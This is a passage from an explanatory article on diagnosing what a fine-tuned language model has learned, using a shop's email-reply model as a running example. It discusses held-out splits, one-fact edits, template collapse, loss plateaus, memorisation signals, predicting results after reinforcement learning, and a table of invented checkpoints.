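If exact match is already low on new emails from familiar customers, the model has either learned only the template or memorised the training set. A large gap between training and held-out loss on the slots indicates memorisation rather than learning only the template.

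On a new reply template, the model may fail because it has never produced such a sentence, even if it has processed the email correctly. To avoid this, the shop can train on several templates and hold out only certain combinations of template and product, much as Zucchet and colleagues held out different sentence patterns for different people.

To detect whether a model ignores the instruction, the test set needs to include instructions that require a different output, such as naming the depot before the product. Rewording the original instruction isn't enough, as the Sokoban experiments showed.

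The shop has to plan these splits before training, and everything it holds out makes the training data a little less varied. With 400 emails in each split, an exact-match rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between splits may be due to chance. The splits also test only the kinds of variation that the shop thought of.

### Step 5: Change one fact

In real data, a fact and the clues to it usually occur together. If a regular customer always orders lamps, a model can get "lamp" from the customer's name or from the order itself, and both methods work on ordinary held-out emails. The shop can tell which method the model uses by changing "lamp" to "kettle" in the email and nothing else. A model that reads the order will change the product in its reply and keep the depot the same.

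If the reply stays the same after the product is changed, the model either ignores the product or takes it from another clue. If the depot in the reply changes as well, the model has linked the product and the depot, which should be independent. The shop should have the model write its most probable reply, without random sampling, so that every difference between the two replies comes from the edit.

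*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) used a similar test throughout training. A small model received a string of characters that could go with any of K targets, followed by a two-character code that determined which one was right. Each evaluation measured the loss with the correct codes and again with the codes shuffled among the examples. While the two losses are equal, the codes make no difference to the model's predictions. On average, a gap between the two losses appeared about halfway through the period before the main drop in loss.

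Part of this lead probably comes from how he defined the two events. He counted a gap of 0.1 nats as the start of dependence on the code, whereas the loss had to fall by half, which is 1.5 nats when K is 20. A developer watching a flat loss curve would still benefit from the more sensitive measure.

If a program wrote the emails, it can also make the edits, and the model only has to generate two short replies per email. With real emails, someone has to check that the edited version makes sense. If an edit changes a lamp to a kettle but leaves a question about the lampshade, no reply is clearly correct. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model understands the email, because a model that copies the first product it finds will pass unless the email says something like "not the lamp, the kettle".

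### Replies that vary, but not with the input

Free-form replies may have no slot to check, and variety in their wording can be misleading. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents in puzzles, web shopping and other tasks. The agent writes some reasoning before each action, and developers often track the entropy of this text to check that it stays varied. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning could stay varied while losing its connection to the task at hand. They call this template collapse. For example, an agent might phrase "Let me look carefully at the board" in many ways without mentioning anything on the board.

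They split the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

The variety in a model's reasoning has two parts. The first is the variety among replies to the same input, which the usual entropy measures track. The second is mutual information, which is how much information the reasoning carries about its input. In template collapse, the first part stays high while the second approaches zero.

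To estimate the second part, they take a batch of inputs and compute how probable each piece of reasoning is under every input in the batch. They then count how often a piece of reasoning is most probable under its own input. With 64 inputs, random guessing would be right 1 time in 64, or 1.6%. During training, this score fell well before the agents' success rate did. Across runs, the best measure of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Because 0.39 is modest, the score is more useful as a warning sign than for predicting the success rate.

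Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which all of an agent's attempts earn about the same reward. These attempts give little information about what to improve, so the updates come mostly from other terms in the objective, which keep the text varied and close to the original model's regardless of the input. When the researchers trained mainly on tasks with more varied rewards, Qwen2.5-3B's peak success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and stayed at 97.9% on Countdown. This cause doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which has no rewards, but the matching test works for any set of replies.

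For the shop, 64 emails would require 4,096 probability calculations and no extra text. Even a perfect model would score only about 74%, because some of the 64 customers would want the same product from the same depot and so have identical replies. The test also doesn't check whether replies are correct. A reply that greets the customer by name is easy to match to its email even if it promises the wrong product.

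### Reading the curves

The shop can use these measurements to interpret its loss curves. After the early fall to the no-input loss, the curve may level off and then drop once for each slot. If the model already recognises products and place names, the curve may have no plateau.

A plateau at the no-input loss doesn't mean that learning has stopped. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small models to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The models learned early to produce the first output, which only required copying a number. For the rest, they mostly repeated one token and the loss hardly changed, but their attention gradually shifted towards the right numbers. Strengthening attention to those positions shortened the plateau, and weakening it made the plateau longer. Gopalani and Hu also observed the repetition early in the pretraining of the Pythia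 and OLMo families of language models.

In Sahasrabudhe's experiment, the loss fell to ln K, where K is the number of possible targets, within a few hundred steps. It stayed there for up to thousands more, then dropped sharply to near zero. The length of the plateau depended on the number of training examples. Raising the learning rate almost sevenfold lengthened the wait for the drop from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. His model had only about 600,000 parameters and he ran most settings only once, so a developer shouldn't expect the same numbers from a large pretrained model.

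Some models never leave the plateau. Xu and colleagues trained models to find the right branch of a star-shaped graph, and saw the same two stages when they fine-tuned Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Token accuracy at the plateau was above the guessing rate because it included the marker that ends the reply. When the paths had six or more steps, none of the models learned to choose the branch better than by guessing. But when the target included the path back from the end of the branch, all the Qwen models learned the task within about 20 updates, even on paths of 20 steps. If the loss stays at the no-input level, the shop should consider adding intermediate steps to the replies before it concludes that the model can't learn the task.

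Sudden drops in the training loss between epochs usually suggest memorisation. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. The training loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the end of the second, with little change in between. To test whether the model was recognising questions it had seen once, they raised and then lowered the learning rate within each epoch. The second-epoch loss was lowest on the questions that the model had first seen at a high learning rate. This is what we would expect from memorisation, since a higher learning rate makes each question change the model's weights more.

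*The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) reproduced a loss pattern that repeats each epoch using the Adam optimiser on a simple quadratic problem, without any neural network. The optimiser and the order of the data can therefore contribute to such patterns. The shop can check for this by computing each saved checkpoint's loss on a fixed set of training emails and a fixed set of held-out ones. It should measure the loss on the slots alone, because including the template would make any change in the slots' loss harder to see.

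A widening gap between training and held-out loss is also a sign of memorisation. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), which used only a few hundred mathematics problems, training loss fell from 0.210 at iteration 200 to 0.004 at iteration 1,000, while validation loss rose from 0.374 to 0.826. But the model may still be improving at the task. Howard and Whitaker's validation accuracy kept rising while the loss got worse, and Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same on long reasoning traces. If the shop's held-out loss on the slots climbs above 2.30 nats, slot accuracy near 10% means the model is only memorising, while accuracy well above 10% means it has learned something and become overconfident.

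### When reinforcement learning comes next

Developers who plan to continue with reinforcement learning need a different test, because the model that scores best after fine-tuning isn't always the best starting point. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025; not the Kang group that ran the school mathematics experiments) fine-tuned models on mathematical reasoning with varying numbers of examples and epochs, then trained each one further by reinforcement learning. Mistral-Nemo-12B's score after fine-tuning kept improving for up to four epochs of fine-tuning, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two.

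They looked for measurements that could predict the final ranking before the expensive second stage. These are the rank correlations between the predicted and actual results:

| Measured after fine-tuning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single attempts | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

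The last measure works because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model sometimes gets right. Two models can both be right in half of their single attempts on a set of problems, even if one always solves the same half and never the rest, while the other solves every problem half of the time. With 64 attempts at each problem, the first still solves 50% of them and the second solves nearly all. Reinforcement learning can make correct attempts more frequent only for the second model.

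Held-out loss is a good predictor here, although it was a poor guide to accuracy in several of the experiments above. An overconfident model makes less varied attempts, which would explain why a rising loss does little harm at first and more later on. But held-out losses aren't comparable between models trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own lowest achievable loss. Kang and colleagues instead compared those models using the 64 attempts, which gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

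Sampling at least 64 answers per problem takes a lot of compute when the answers are long. The results also cover only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers left Qwen3 out of the prediction tests because its final scores hardly depended on the fine-tuning.

### Five checkpoints with the same token accuracy

The table below describes five invented checkpoints of the shop's model, all with 95.5% token accuracy on the training data. The "new emails" are from familiar customers and come with the usual instruction. The last two columns give the share of edits after which the right slot changed correctly and no other slot changed.

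| What the model does | Held-out loss | Exact match, new emails | Exact match, new customers | Exact match, new instruction wording | Product edits followed | Depot edits followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the depot, guesses the product | 0.12 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Has memorised half of the training emails | 0.35 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Knows what regular customers order, guesses for the others | 0.12 | 51% | 1% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
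| Reads English emails but not French ones, and only with the usual instruction | 0.12 | 51% | 51% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads English emails but not French ones, with any wording | 0.12 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

(Half of the emails are from regular customers, who always place the same order, and half are in English.)

Four of the five also have the same held-out loss, so the no-input comparison identifies only the model that has memorised its emails. The other four each need a different remedy. The model that guesses the product may only need more training, since the second slot's loss may still be on its plateau. The one that relies on regular customers needs emails in which those customers order something unusual. The fourth model needs varied instructions as well as more French emails. No column shows the cause of the last model's problem, because French emails are equally common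 in every split. The shop would find it by sorting the held-out emails by how much each one helped the model and reading the ones that helped least.
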